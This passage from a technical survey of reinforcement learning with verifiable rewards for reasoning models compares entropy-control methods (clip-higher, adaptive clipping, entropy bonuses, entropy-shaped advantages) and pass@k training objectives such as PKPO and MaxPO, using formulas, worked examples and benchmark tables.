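and multiply the increasing updates by 1 + λ and the decreasing ones by 1 − λ. If D is 3 and I is 1, for example, λ is 0.5 and both totals become 1.5. The estimated net change in entropy is then zero, whether the uncertainty being preserved lies between correct methods or between mistakes. Xu and colleagues report steadier entropy and better results on six mathematics benchmarks than with their baselines, which include clip-higher, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov. This is evidence about accuracy and stability and does not establish an effect on coverage.

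### Ranges that adapt to the token or the problem

Clip-higher also gives more room to tokens that need none. At ε<sub>high</sub> = 0.2, a token with probability 0.80 stops receiving a gradient once it passes 0.96, but at 0.28 nothing stops it short of 1. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective*, therefore make the limit depend on the token's current probability, as ε = απ + β with a negative α. The highest probability that a token can reach before clipping is then

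$$\pi_{\text{limit}} = \frac{(1+\beta)\,\pi_{\text{old}}}{1-\alpha\,\pi_{\text{old}}}$$

With α = −0.25 and β = 0.35, for instance, a token with probability 0.01 could rise by 35%, while one at 0.80 could rise only to 0.90. Applying the same approach to the lower limit allows larger cuts to the probability of unlikely tokens in wrong answers, which reduces entropy.

Chen and colleagues use the two adjustments at different times. One schedule raises entropy in the first half of training and lowers it in the second. Another lets entropy fall, raises it and then lowers it again. A third switches to raising entropy whenever it drops to 20% of its initial value, and switches back when entropy passes a ceiling that declines during training. They report that these schedules prevent collapse and improve benchmark results for Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Their mathematics tests use at most 32 answers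 per problem, too few to measure pass@128. All three schedules reduce entropy late in training, which may make single answers more accurate but could make rare correct solutions rarer.

Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization*, adapt the upper limit to the problem instead. They consider an update that maximizes the average advantage minus λ times the divergence from the sampling model. For a single problem, the best ratio for each answer is proportional to e<sup>A/λ</sup>, or roughly 1 + A/λ when A/λ is small, so an answer with a larger advantage should have more room to rise. A correct rollout's advantage, without division by the standard deviation, is 1 − c/G when c of G rollouts are correct. This leads to the rule

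$$\varepsilon_{\text{high}}(c) = \varepsilon_{\text{low}} + (\varepsilon_{\max}-\varepsilon_{\text{low}})\,\frac{G-c}{G-1}$$

With eight rollouts per group, ε<sub>low</sub> = 0.2 and ε<sub>max</sub> = 0.28, the upper limit is 0.28 for the only correct rollout in a group, about 0.246 when four are correct and 0.211 when seven are. The derivation treats each problem separately, although all problems share the same parameters.

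Their main experiments use GSPO, a variant of GRPO that clips one ratio per answer, the geometric mean of its token ratios. These ratios stay much closer to 1 than token ratios do, so the clipping limits are far smaller. The table gives average pass@1 and pass@256, in per cent, on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Distance of the limits from 1 | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
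| 0.003 on both sides | 36.8 / 76.2 | 22.7 / 56.5 |
| 0.003 below, 0.005 above | 37.7 / 74.1 | 23.0 / 59.2 |
| 0.003 below, 0.003 to 0.005 above | 37.9 / 76.3 | 24.1 / 63.4 |

Raising the upper limit for all problems lowered pass@256 by about 2 points on the Qwen model and increased it by about 3 on the Llama model. The adaptive rule did best on Llama and tied for best with the narrow range on Qwen. Each result comes from one training run. Jia and colleagues repeated the Qwen runs three times but tested only the differences in pass@1 for significance. The adaptive rule scored 1.7 points higher than the wider fixed range on AIME 2024 and 1.9 points lower on AMC.

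An experiment that branched from one checkpoint gives better evidence that clipping itself matters. From step 600 of the run with the wider fixed range, when clipping was becoming frequent, training continued with either the same range or the adaptive rule. Pass@256 declined with the fixed range but held up with the adaptive rule.

Late in training, the Qwen model solved an average of 10.9 AIME 2024 problems more than 5% of the time with the adaptive rule, 8.5 with the wider fixed range, and 6.7 with the narrow one. This count is closer to Cover@0.05 than to pass@256 because it excludes problems the model solves only rarely.

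The pass@256 results don't include the base model, so they don't show whether any of these ranges preserves coverage. Jia and colleagues compare another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, with its trained versions, but only up to k = 16. On AIME 2024, pass@16 was 60.0% for the base model, 73.3% with fixed limits and 76.7% with the adaptive rule.

### Where changing the range fails

Entropy can rise too far. In the GSM8K runs, it grew out of control at ε<sub>low</sub> = 0.1 for all three upper limits but not at 0.15, so a small change in ε<sub>low</sub> can have a large effect. *DAPO* links very high entropy to gibberish and repetition, though entropy rose slowly in its best runs. Removing the upper limit also made results less consistent. In the three runs of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the standard deviation of MATH500 accuracy was 11 points without the limit and 2 with it.

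Even when training remains stable, higher entropy may bring little benefit. In the runs by Jin and colleagues, a higher upper clipping limit kept entropy up but hardly changed accuracy. In the 32B runs by Cui and colleagues, it improved results on AIME 2024 but worsened them on MATH500.

Clip-higher has not reliably prevented narrowing either. Yue and colleagues found that DAPO-32B, like other trained models they tested, fell behind its base model at large k, although Wen and colleagues found it ahead on AIME when the reasoning also had to be correct. When Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with DAPO themselves, the trained model also had a lower pass@256 than its base model on the Omni-MATH test set. DAPO changes several parts of training besides the clipping range, so these results cannot isolate the clipping range's effect.

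Raising the upper clipping limit can directly help only with problems for which training has sampled a correct answer. Most groups sampled for rarely solved problems contain no correct answer. In plain GRPO, every advantage in such a group is zero, so neither clipping limit has any effect.

A useful check before adjusting either limit is how many tokens the training program clips on each side. If it clips almost none, the range has little effect. Otherwise, 0.2 and 0.28 are a reasonable starting point. Changing one limit at a time makes it easier to tell which one caused a rise in entropy or a change in held-out pass@k.

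## Adding an entropy bonus

Clipping and token-level restraints slow the fall of entropy by holding back some updates. An entropy bonus makes entropy part of what training maximizes:

$$J_\lambda(\theta) = J(\theta) + \lambda\,H(\pi_\theta)$$

J is the GRPO objective, H is policy entropy, and the coefficient λ sets the weight of entropy relative to reward. The bonus has long worked well in robotics and games, but its results with language models are mixed.

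### What the bonus does to one next-token distribution

Entropy is highest when every token in the vocabulary is equally likely, so the bonus pulls each next-token distribution towards that state. Under the natural policy gradient, a step of size c on the bonus alone changes the logit of token a by −c(log π(a) + H), which gives

$$\pi'(a) \propto \pi(a)^{\,1-c}$$

Sampling at temperature 1/(1 − c) would produce this distribution. Every token less likely than e<sup>−H</sup> gets a higher logit, whether or not it makes sense in context.

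Suppose a vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. At some position, the model gives one sensible token a probability of 0.90 and another almost 0.10, while the other 99,998 nonsense tokens share a total of 0.00001. The table shows a step with c = 0.1. The last two rows assume that every position in the answer is like this one.

| | Before | Bonus on all tokens | Bonus on the two sensible tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
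| First sensible token | 0.900 | 0.878 | 0.878 |
| Second sensible token | 0.100 | 0.122 | 0.122 |
| All nonsense tokens together | 0.00001 | 0.00010 | 0.00001 |
| Chance of nonsense in 1,000 tokens | 1% | 9% | 1% |
| Chance of nonsense in 8,000 tokens | 8% | 54% | 8% |

The second sensible token's probability rises by about a fifth, but the nonsense becomes almost ten times as likely. With a basic gradient step, the nonsense grows more slowly because each logit change is also multiplied by the token's probability. The reward makes nonsense less likely when it spoils an answer, so the outcome depends on the relative strength of the entropy bonus and the reward.

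### Why a fixed coefficient is hard to set

Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, derives a bound that shows both sides of this balance. If training has almost converged, so that the remaining gradient has size ε, the gap between the best achievable reward on a problem and the model's expected reward is at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\lambda C} + \lambda\,\big(T\log|V| - \log N\big)$$

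C depends on the model's current probabilities, T is the maximum answer length, |V| is the vocabulary size and N is the number of optimal answers. A larger λ reduces the first term, which comes from incomplete training, but increases the second, which is the bias the bonus introduces.

For a 1,000-token answer and a vocabulary of 150,000, the second term is about 11,900λ if only one answer is optimal, and still about 11,700λ if 10<sup>100</sup> answers are. A right answer earns a reward of 1, so the bound is uninformative unless λ is below about 0.00009. This shows why a coefficient that suits a game with a few hundred actions may not suit a language model. It does not prove that a larger λ does harm, and training programs often average entropy over tokens instead of summing it, which changes the scale of λ.

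Shen also ran a toy test with 100,000 possible actions. The bonus improved results when 10 or 15 of the actions were optimal, but not when only 1 or 5 were.

He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, found that the usable range of coefficients can be narrow. They trained Skywork-OR1, a family of open reasoning models, from DeepSeek-R1's distilled models. They tried five fixed coefficients, starting from the same 7B checkpoint each time. At 0.0001, entropy still fell towards zero. At 0.0005, 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01, entropy eventually rose sharply and the model broke down, sooner with larger coefficients. Yet in an earlier experiment, 0.005 had prevented collapse and given better test results than 0.001.

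The effect of the coefficient also depends on the training data. With a coefficient of 0.001 and otherwise identical settings, entropy fell steadily on one mathematics dataset and rose steadily on another, so a value tuned on one dataset may fail on the next. It may also fail later in the same run. Shen trained with a constant coefficient that kept entropy stable at first, but entropy began to swing widely after step 200 while accuracy levelled off.

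Groups in which every rollout is wrong make the problem worse. Their advantages are all zero, so the bonus alone determines their effect on the update, and it spreads probability without any information about which answers are right. He and colleagues therefore drop groups with zero advantage from the batch. This makes training more stable, but the bonus then cannot act directly on a boundary problem until training has sampled a correct answer to it.

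### Adjusting the coefficient to a target entropy

Instead of choosing a coefficient, He and colleagues choose a minimum entropy and let the coefficient follow. At each step k, the training program measures the current entropy e<sub>k</sub> and applies

$$\lambda_k = \begin{cases} c_k & \text{if } e_k \le e_{\text{target}} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad c_{k+1} = \begin{cases} c_k + \Delta & \text{if } e_k < e_{\text{target}} \\ c_k - \Delta & \text{if } e_k > e_{\text{target}}\end{cases}$$

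They start from c<sub>0</sub> = 0 and use a target of 0.2 and a Δ of 0.005. After four steps below the target, the coefficient is 0.02, twice the largest fixed value that had caused a breakdown. It can be that high because the bonus switches off as soon as entropy passes the target. The printed formula doesn't stop c from falling below zero, so an implementation needs to add that limit. Otherwise, 40 steps above the target would leave c at −0.2, and the bonus would lower entropy when it next switched on.

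With this rule, the entropy of Skywork-OR1-Math-7B generally stayed at or above 0.2 throughout training, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose steadily. The rule also kept entropy from collapsing in a run with four updates per batch, but entropy remained unstable. He and colleagues suspect that the bonus was raising the probability of many unintended tokens, and they recommend the rule only for one or two updates per batch.

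With one update per batch, the bonus may add little. A 7B run with no entropy control scored 69.2% on AIME 2024, 53.3% on AIME 2025 and 50.5% on LiveCodeBench. The released Skywork-OR1-7B, trained with one update per batch and the adaptive bonus, scored 70.2%, 54.6% and 47.6%. The two runs differ in other ways, so the comparison is rough. Jin and colleagues also found that an adjusted bonus could hold entropy near its starting value but did not clearly improve accuracy.

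The report on Skywork-OR1 measures accuracy but not coverage. Yang's test of Skywork-OR1-7B did not establish a loss of coverage. That is weak evidence that the model kept its coverage, and the test cannot separate the effect of the entropy bonus from that of the rest of the training recipe.

### Limiting the bonus to plausible tokens

An adaptive coefficient changes the strength of the bonus but still applies it to the whole vocabulary. Shen's method, AEnt, restricts it to the most likely tokens at each position. The training program keeps a fixed share of the vocabulary, S, rescales the probabilities of those tokens so that they add up to 1, and calculates the entropy of the result:

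$$\tilde H = -\sum_{a\in S}\tilde\pi(a)\log\tilde\pi(a), \qquad \tilde\pi(a) = \frac{\pi(a)}{\sum_{b\in S}\pi(b)}$$

The last column of the table of sensible and nonsense tokens shows the intended effect. AEnt also adjusts λ, but it keeps entropy within a range instead of above a single target. It raises λ in proportion to the shortfall when the restricted entropy falls below the range, and lowers λ in proportion to the excess when the restricted entropy goes above it. Fixed limits on λ prevent it from overshooting.

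In the toy test, the restricted bonus improved results even with five or fewer optimal actions. Shen also reports that AEnt outperformed the baselines on mathematics benchmarks with several base models and datasets. The restriction assumes that tokens to which the base model assigns very low probability are rarely useful. This is reasonable for most positions, but the bonus does not help the model find a correct solution that depends on an excluded token.

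A related approach selects positions instead of tokens and updates the model only where its next-token entropy is highest. It also concentrates training on the points where the model has real alternatives, though without adding a bonus. In a study of training with few examples, Liu and colleagues compared it with an ordinary entropy bonus on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The selective updates scored 36.4% in physics and 40.1% in code, compared with 34.4% and 38.3% for the bonus, but the bonus was 0.3 points ahead in medicine. With the bonus, entropy grew out of control late in the run. The scores are mostly for single answers, so they don't measure coverage.

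### Adding entropy to the advantage

Cheng, Huang and colleagues, in *Reasoning with Exploration*, use entropy to decide how strongly to reinforce a token, without making higher entropy a goal. They found that entropy is higher at words that connect steps of an argument, such as "because" and "however", and in sentences where the model checks its work. Their method adds a term to the advantage of each token:

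$$A'_t = A_t + \min\!\left(\alpha H_t,\ \frac{|A_t|}{\kappa}\right)$$

The training program treats H<sub>t</sub>, the entropy at position t, as a fixed number, so the update has no gradient that directly raises entropy. Cheng and colleagues set κ to 2, which limits the added term to half the size of the original advantage and prevents a negative advantage from becoming positive. They set α to 0.4 for GRPO and 0.1 for PPO.

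For example, if a token with entropy 1.0 is in a correct answer with an advantage of 1.73, its advantage becomes 1.73 + 0.4 = 2.13. If the token is in a wrong answer with an advantage of −0.58, the limit reduces the added term to 0.29, and the advantage becomes −0.58 + 0.29 = −0.29. The method therefore reinforces successes more and penalizes failures less at uncertain positions. Reinforcing a token at such a position raises its probability, which lowers the entropy there and shrinks the added term in later updates.

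The following results are in per cent. The baselines already use clip-higher.

| Model | AIME 2025, pass@256 | AIME 2024, pass@256 | AMC23, pass@128 | MATH500, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 50.0 | 66.7 | 90.4 | 88.8 |
| GRPO | 50.0 | 46.7 | 91.6 | 65.4 |
| GRPO, ordinary entropy bonus | 50.0 | 50.0 | 90.4 | 70.4 |
| GRPO, entropy in the advantage | 53.3 | 56.7 | 91.6 | 74.0 |
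| PPO | 43.3 | 46.7 | 85.5 | 68.4 |
| PPO, entropy in the advantage | 56.7 | 50.0 | 88.0 | 75.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, base | 50.7 | 70.0 | 90.0 | 88.6 |
| GRPO | 57.4 | 83.3 | 92.8 | 94.6 |
| GRPO, entropy in the advantage | 63.6 | 80.0 | 95.2 | 94.8 |

On Qwen2.5-7B, the shaped advantage recovered only part of the coverage that GRPO lost. Across the 60 AIME problems, the base model solved 35, GRPO 29, GRPO with an ordinary entropy bonus 30, and GRPO with the shaped advantage 33. Cheng and colleagues emphasize that their method beat the base model on AIME 2025, but with GRPO it did so by only one problem.

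MATH500 has many more problems and shows the same pattern, though only at k = 16. GRPO solved 117 fewer problems than the base model, the ordinary bonus reduced that deficit to 92, and the shaped advantage reduced it to 74. GRPO's deficit is far larger than other studies have found on this benchmark, so the size of the recovery may not carry over to other training setups.

After training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored higher than its base model on all four benchmarks, but most of the gain came from plain GRPO. On a 3B Llama model, the shaped advantage raised AIME scores relative to GRPO but lowered pass@128 on AMC23 from GRPO's 69.9% to 65.1%. The base model scored 73.5%, higher than both.

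The method still needs tuning. With PPO, raising α from 0.1 to 0.4 lowered the average score from 51.9% to 47.1%, and at 0.4 the method beat the baseline on only four of eight measures.

### When lowering entropy works better

Some researchers recommend penalizing entropy instead of rewarding it. Gai and colleagues tested both and found that the better choice depended on the task. The bonus beat plain GRPO on Countdown but did worse on MATH500, and the penalty had the reverse effects.

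They propose that the deciding factor is solution multiplicity, the average number of distinct correct solutions per problem. They measured it on 200 problems from each of four tasks and compared it with the change in pass@8 when they added an entropy bonus.

| Task | Correct solutions per problem | Change in pass@8 with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 1.5 | −9.0% |
| Math | 3.7 | −6.0% |
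| Countdown-3 | 6.5 | +1.0% |
| Countdown | 15.7 | +3.4% |

Knights and Knaves is a family of logic puzzles about who is lying. An entropy bonus spreads probability over both right and wrong answers, so right answers should receive a larger share of that probability when there are more of them. This agrees with Shen's bound, in which the bias falls as the number of optimal answers rises.

Four tasks are limited evidence for a rule. Even if multiplicity had no influence, they would fall in this order by chance one time in 24, and they also differ in difficulty and in the kind of reasoning they need. A loss at k = 8 also does not imply a loss of coverage. If the bonus lowered a problem's success rate from 0.3 to 0.2, pass@8 would drop from 0.94 to 0.83, but pass@256 would stay at almost 1. The same bonus could help on boundary problems, which contribute little to pass@8. The experiment therefore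 supports using a bonus where the checker accepts many different solutions, but it does not show how a bonus affects pass@k at large k on tasks such as competition mathematics.

Lowering entropy can improve accuracy because a model's most likely answer is often right. Suppose a model chooses between one right and one wrong answer, and training sharpens the distribution by squaring both probabilities and rescaling them. A success rate of 0.6 rises to 0.69, but a success rate of 0.02 falls to 0.0004, which lowers pass@256 on that problem from 0.994 to 0.10. An entropy penalty may therefore suit users who need one answer, but on boundary problems it risks the loss that the other remedies try to prevent.

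### Entropy spent on wrong answers

Wrong answers can account for most of a model's entropy, especially on boundary problems. For a problem with success rate p, the entropy of the model's complete answers has three parts:

$$H_{\text{answer}} = h(p) + p\,H_{\text{right}} + (1-p)\,H_{\text{wrong}}$$

H<sub>right</sub> and H<sub>wrong</sub> measure the variety within the right and wrong answers, and h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) is the uncertainty about whether an answer will be right. On a boundary problem with p = 0.02, H<sub>wrong</sub> has 49 times the weight of H<sub>right</sub>.

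An entropy bonus also gives little incentive to raise p itself. A 1,000-token answer with an average entropy of 0.2 per token has a total entropy of 200. If right and wrong answers have equal entropy, raising p from 0.02 to 0.03 adds only 0.04 to the total, while raising the entropy of the wrong answers by 1% adds almost 2.

The Qwen2.5-7B runs by Cheng and colleagues fit this argument. The ordinary bonus raised entropy above the GRPO baseline, with a sharp spike, while the shaped advantage left it slightly below the baseline. Despite its lower entropy, the shaped advantage had higher pass@k than the ordinary bonus on all four benchmarks.

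In *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning*, Venkatkrishna, Daheim and Gurevych (2026) trained Olmo-3-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics with 16 rollouts per problem and compared each method's rollouts with GRPO's on the same prompts. A method "rescues" a group of rollouts if it finds a correct answer where GRPO found none, and loses a group if it finds none where GRPO found one.

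Neither an entropy bonus nor a higher sampling temperature rescued more groups than it lost in the Olmo runs. Late in training, the bonus produced well-formed answers, but most of the extra entropy went to incorrect ones. The temperature method, taken from the Polaris training recipe, raises the temperature when entropy falls below a threshold. It produced more rollouts with no readable answer than GRPO did, and its net loss of groups grew during training.

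Compared with GRPO, the bonus lowered average accuracy on six benchmarks by 0.5 points on Olmo and 2.4 points on Qwen. Raising the temperature lowered it by 1.5 points on Olmo and increased it by 0.4 points on Qwen. Venkatkrishna and colleagues report only pass@1 after training, so the rescued groups are indirect evidence about coverage.

Their alternative adds small amounts of learned noise to the model's parameters and samples each group from several of the resulting models. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely but never changes which tokens rank above others, whereas parameter noise can make a different token the most likely. The version with four noisy models per group rescued more groups than it lost and raised average accuracy by 1.1 points on Olmo and 1.5 on Qwen, but training took about 1.5 times as long as with GRPO.

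These results are not a reason to use a low temperature during training. In a test on a 32B model, He and colleagues found that learning was slower when they sampled rollouts at 0.6 than at 1.0, even with adaptive entropy control. A temperature of 1.0 samples from the model's own distribution, while 0.6 sharpens that distribution before the alternatives have been tried, so 1.0 is a sensible default. Before going higher or adding a bonus, a developer can count rescued and lost groups in a short trial run to see whether the extra entropy leads to correct answers.

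## Training for pass@k instead of pass@1

Training on pass@k rewards the model when at least one of k rollouts is correct, so variety helps only if it produces a correct answer. An entropy bonus, by contrast, rewards variety whether or not it leads to correct answers. Switching GRPO to pass@k requires changing only the reward or the advantage.

### The gradient on one problem

The derivative of pass@k with respect to a problem's success rate p, given earlier, leads directly to its gradient with respect to the model's parameters:

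$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{pass@}k = k(1-p)^{k-1}\,\nabla_\theta\, p$$

The ∇p on the right is the gradient of pass@1. Training for pass@k therefore multiplies the pass@1 gradient on each problem by k times the probability that k − 1 other attempts all fail. This factor is above 1 only for problems with a success rate below 0.26 at k = 8, or below about 0.02 at k = 256.

Plain GRPO does not follow the pass@1 gradient exactly either, because it divides the advantages by their standard deviation. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2025) shows that with many rollouts and one update per batch, this division multiplies the pass@1 gradient by 1/√(p(1 − p)). The table compares the factors.

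| Success rate p | Pass@1 | Plain GRPO | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1 | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| 0.30 | 1 | 2.2 | 0.66 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 3.3 | 0.0000008 |

Plain GRPO already gives the problem at 0.02 about three times the factor of the one at 0.30, and pass@8 raises that ratio to about eleven. The two methods differ most on the problem that the model nearly always solves, which plain GRPO keeps training on. Pass@8 gives that problem a factor close to zero, which should reduce the overtraining described earlier.

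### Estimating the gradient from a group of rollouts

The training program does not know p, so it has to estimate the gradient from the rollouts. Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, derive an unbiased estimate, which they call PKPO, for any k up to the number of rollouts n. It considers every possible set of k rollouts, gives a set a reward of 1 if any member is correct, and credits that reward to all its members. Averaging over the sets gives each rollout the weight

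$$r_i = \begin{cases} \dfrac{k}{n} & \text{if rollout } i \text{ is correct} \\[2ex] \dfrac{k}{n}\,\rho(n-1,\,c,\,k-1) & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

Here c is the number of correct rollouts, and ρ(n, c, k) is the pass@k estimator used for evaluation. A correct rollout belongs to a fraction k/n of the sets, and each of those sets succeeds. A wrong rollout belongs to just as many sets, but each succeeds only if at least one of the other k − 1 members is correct. The program multiplies the gradient of each rollout's log-probability by the rollout's weight and sums the results.

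Suppose n = 8, k = 4 and one rollout is correct. The correct rollout has a weight of 4/8 = 0.5. For each wrong rollout, ρ(7, 1, 3) = 1 − 20/35 = 0.429, so its weight is 0.214. The table shows the weights for other values of c, before and after subtracting the group's mean weight as a baseline.

| Correct rollouts | Weight if correct | Weight if wrong | Correct, minus mean | Wrong, minus mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
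| 0 | | 0 | | 0 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.214 | 0.250 | −0.036 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.357 | 0.107 | −0.036 |
| 4 | 0.500 | 0.486 | 0.007 | −0.007 |
| 5 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |

Wrong rollouts start with positive weights, but these are lower than the correct rollouts' weights, so subtracting the baseline makes them negative. When five of the eight rollouts are correct, every set of four contains at least one correct rollout. All the weights are then equal, so subtracting the baseline reduces them to zero and the problem provides no training signal. Plain GRPO would still give the correct rollouts an advantage of +0.77 and the wrong ones −1.29.

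Walder and Karkhanis use a different baseline in their experiments. They subtract from each set's reward the reward that the set would have had without rollout i. Removing a wrong rollout never changes whether a set succeeds, so its weight is zero. A correct rollout gets credit only for sets in which it is the only success. In the example, its weight is 0.500 when c = 1, 0.286 when c = 2 and 0.014 when c = 5. This version therefore never penalizes wrong rollouts directly, and wrong answers become less likely only because correct ones become more likely.

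### Pass@k Training as a change to GRPO

Chen and colleagues (not the group behind the adaptive clipping schedules) started from GRPO instead and developed three versions of Pass@k Training. The simplest divides the rollouts into separate sets of k, calculates an advantage for each set, and gives it to every member. The second draws overlapping sets at random from the same rollouts. With 32 rollouts, it had about the same pass@k as the simplest version with 128, but its results fluctuated around step 400. The third removes the randomness of sampling sets by averaging over all possible sets.

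Thrampoulidis and colleagues simplify the resulting advantages to

$$A_{\text{correct}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\hat\rho}{\hat\rho}}, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = -\frac{c}{n-c}\,A_{\text{correct}}$$

where ρ̂ is the group's estimated pass@k. With n = 8 and k = 4, the advantages are 1.00 and −0.14 for one correct rollout and 0.12 and −0.12 for four. Plain GRPO gives 2.65 and −0.38 for one correct rollout and 1 and −1 for four. Ignoring signs, the advantages in the whole group add up to 2.0 for one correct rollout and 1.0 for four under Pass@k Training, compared with 5.3 and 8.0 under plain GRPO. Pass@k Training therefore puts more effort into the rarely solved problem, while GRPO puts more into the half-solved one.

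Within each group, Pass@k Training multiplies the advantages of correct and wrong rollouts by the same number, which is 0.38 when one rollout is correct and 0.12 when four are. A developer can therefore implement it by rescaling the advantages in existing GRPO code.

The rescaling changes what training maximizes. When n is much larger than k, Thrampoulidis and colleagues show that Pass@k Training follows the gradient of

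$$\frac{2}{k}\arcsin\sqrt{\mathrm{pass@}k}$$

This function rises whenever pass@k rises, so on a single problem both peak at the same point. But they weight problems differently before reaching it. At k = 8, the arcsine version gives a problem with a success rate of 0.02 about seven times the weight of a problem with a rate of 0.30, compared with eleven times for pass@8. Shaping the advantages and maximizing pass@k directly are closely related ways of giving hard problems more weight.

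### Bias, variance and group size

An unbiased estimate can still vary widely between groups of rollouts. Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026) point out in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* that the weights in Walder and Karkhanis's experiments are never negative, so their average is usually above zero, which adds noise to the gradient without adding information. Their method, MaxPO, uses the advantage u<sub>i</sub> − v<sub>i</sub>, where u<sub>i</sub> is the average reward of the sets of k rollouts that contain rollout i and v<sub>i</sub> is the average reward of those that don't.

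In the example with one correct rollout, the correct rollout has u = 1 and v = 0, so its advantage is 1. Each wrong rollout has an advantage of 0.429 − 0.571 = −0.143. The eight advantages add up to zero, as they do in every group. The estimate remains unbiased because v<sub>i</sub> does not depend on rollout i.

Takashiro and colleagues also found that several existing methods are more alike than their derivations suggest. For right-or-wrong rewards, Pass@k Training computes the same advantages as MaxPO, except for a constant factor and division by the standard deviation of the sets' rewards. This standard deviation varies from problem to problem, so dividing by it changes how much each problem contributes to the total. Subtracting the mean from the original weights, as in the table above, also gives the MaxPO advantages times a constant.

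| Method | Estimate of the pass@k gradient | Average advantage in a group | Group size needed for a signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKPO, as in its experiments | Unbiased | Zero or positive | At least k |
| MaxPO | Unbiased | Zero | At least k + 1 |
| Pass@k Training | Biased | Zero | At least k + 1 |

PKPO and MaxPO also work with graded rewards, such as the share of unit tests a program passes. For these rewards, they maximize max@k, the expected best reward among k rollouts, which equals pass@k when every reward is 0 or 1.

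The required group size rules out training directly for very large k. Walder and Karkhanis prove that no unbiased estimate of pass@k exists with fewer than k rollouts, so training for pass@256 would need at least 256 rollouts per problem. Even a group of exactly k is a poor choice, because it contains only one set of k rollouts, and PKPO then gets a signal only when exactly one of them is correct. In their tests with groups of 16, training Gemma2-9B, an open model from Google, for pass@16 gave it a pass@16 of 44.8% on the MATH benchmark, while training it for pass@8 gave it a pass@16 of 48.4%.

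Larger values of k can also slow learning because they make the advantages smaller. Chen and colleagues saw this on maze problems when they compared k = 4, 8 and 16. Raising the learning rate made up for the slowdown. With a rate of 4 × 10<sup>−6</sup>, training was faster at k = 8 than at k = 4.

### Gains over other training methods

Walder and Karkhanis trained Gemma2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B with 16 rollouts per problem. They used MATH, programming problems, and the easy public problems of ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual pattern puzzles. The table shows pass@1 and pass@16 on held-out problems, as percentages averaged over three runs.

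| Model and task | Trained for pass@1 | Trained for pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B, MATH | 22.2 / 42.6 | 20.7 / 48.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 51.2 / 56.8 | 48.6 / 61.9 |
| Gemma2-9B, code | 37.7 / 61.0 | 35.8 / 71.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 67.4 / 72.8 | 63.6 / 79.3 |
| Gemma2-9B, ARC-AGI-1 | 2.0 / 8.2 | 26.7 / 44.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ARC-AGI-1 | 3.3 / 8.0 | 29.7 / 43.1 |

On mathematics and code, training for pass@8 raised pass@16 by 5 to 11 points and lowered pass@1 by 2 to 4. On ARC-AGI-1, it raised both metrics by a wide margin. Training for pass@1 almost stalled there. Gemma2-9B found a correct answer to only 12% of the training problems over the whole run, compared with 84% when it trained for pass@8.

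An entropy bonus helped much less. Walder and Karkhanis tried several coefficients for each model and task and reported the best result. On MATH, the bonus gave Gemma2-9B a pass@16 of 44.0%, about 1 point above training for pass@1. On ARC-AGI-1, pass@16 was 8.9%.

The pass@1 runs in this comparison subtract the average reward of the other rollouts but, unlike plain GRPO, do not divide by the standard deviation, so they give rare successes less weight than GRPO does. In a group of 16, a lone correct rollout has about 1.9 times the weight that each correct rollout would have if eight were correct, compared with 3.9 times in plain GRPO. Part of the gain on ARC-AGI-1 might therefore disappear in a comparison with plain GRPO.

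Takashiro and colleagues compared MaxPO with GRPO, PKPO and the entropy-shaped advantage of Cheng and colleagues. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with k = 2, then averaged the results over five mathematics benchmarks, with 1,024 samples per problem. GRPO was competitive on pass@k for very small k, but MaxPO led at moderate and large k. Its pass@256 was 5.2% higher than PKPO's on the Qwen model and 2.4% higher on the Llama model. At the end of the Llama runs, gradient variance, estimated indirectly from the optimizer's running averages, was 77% lower for MaxPO than for PKPO.

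These results suggest that the k used in training need not match the k used in evaluation. At k = 2, the factor k(1 − p)<sup>k−1</sup> is 2(1 − p), which only mildly favors hard problems, yet the benefit over the other methods extended to 256 samples.

### Gains over the base model

Chen and colleagues compared Pass@k Training with the base model and with ordinary Pass@1 Training, which is GRPO with clip-higher and equal weight for every token. The table gives pass@1 and pass@k in per cent. Enigmata is a collection of logic puzzles, and KORBench is a general reasoning test. The paper's tables omit the value of k for the pass@k column, but the experiments on the choice of k went no higher than 16.

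| Model and test | Base model | Pass@1 Training | Pass@k Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Enigmata | 4.7 / 10.1 | 12.9 / 21.3 | 17.9 / 29.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ARC-AGI-1 | 2.4 / 4.8 | 3.3 / 3.8 | 4.0 / 5.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, KORBench | 36.5 / 45.9 | 37.7 / 45.6 | 47.7 / 63.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AIME 2025 | 4.2 / 15.8 | 5.4 / 19.1 | 7.1 / 22.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, Enigmata | 10.9 / 21.6 | 45.2 / 56.0 | 44.5 / 57.4 |

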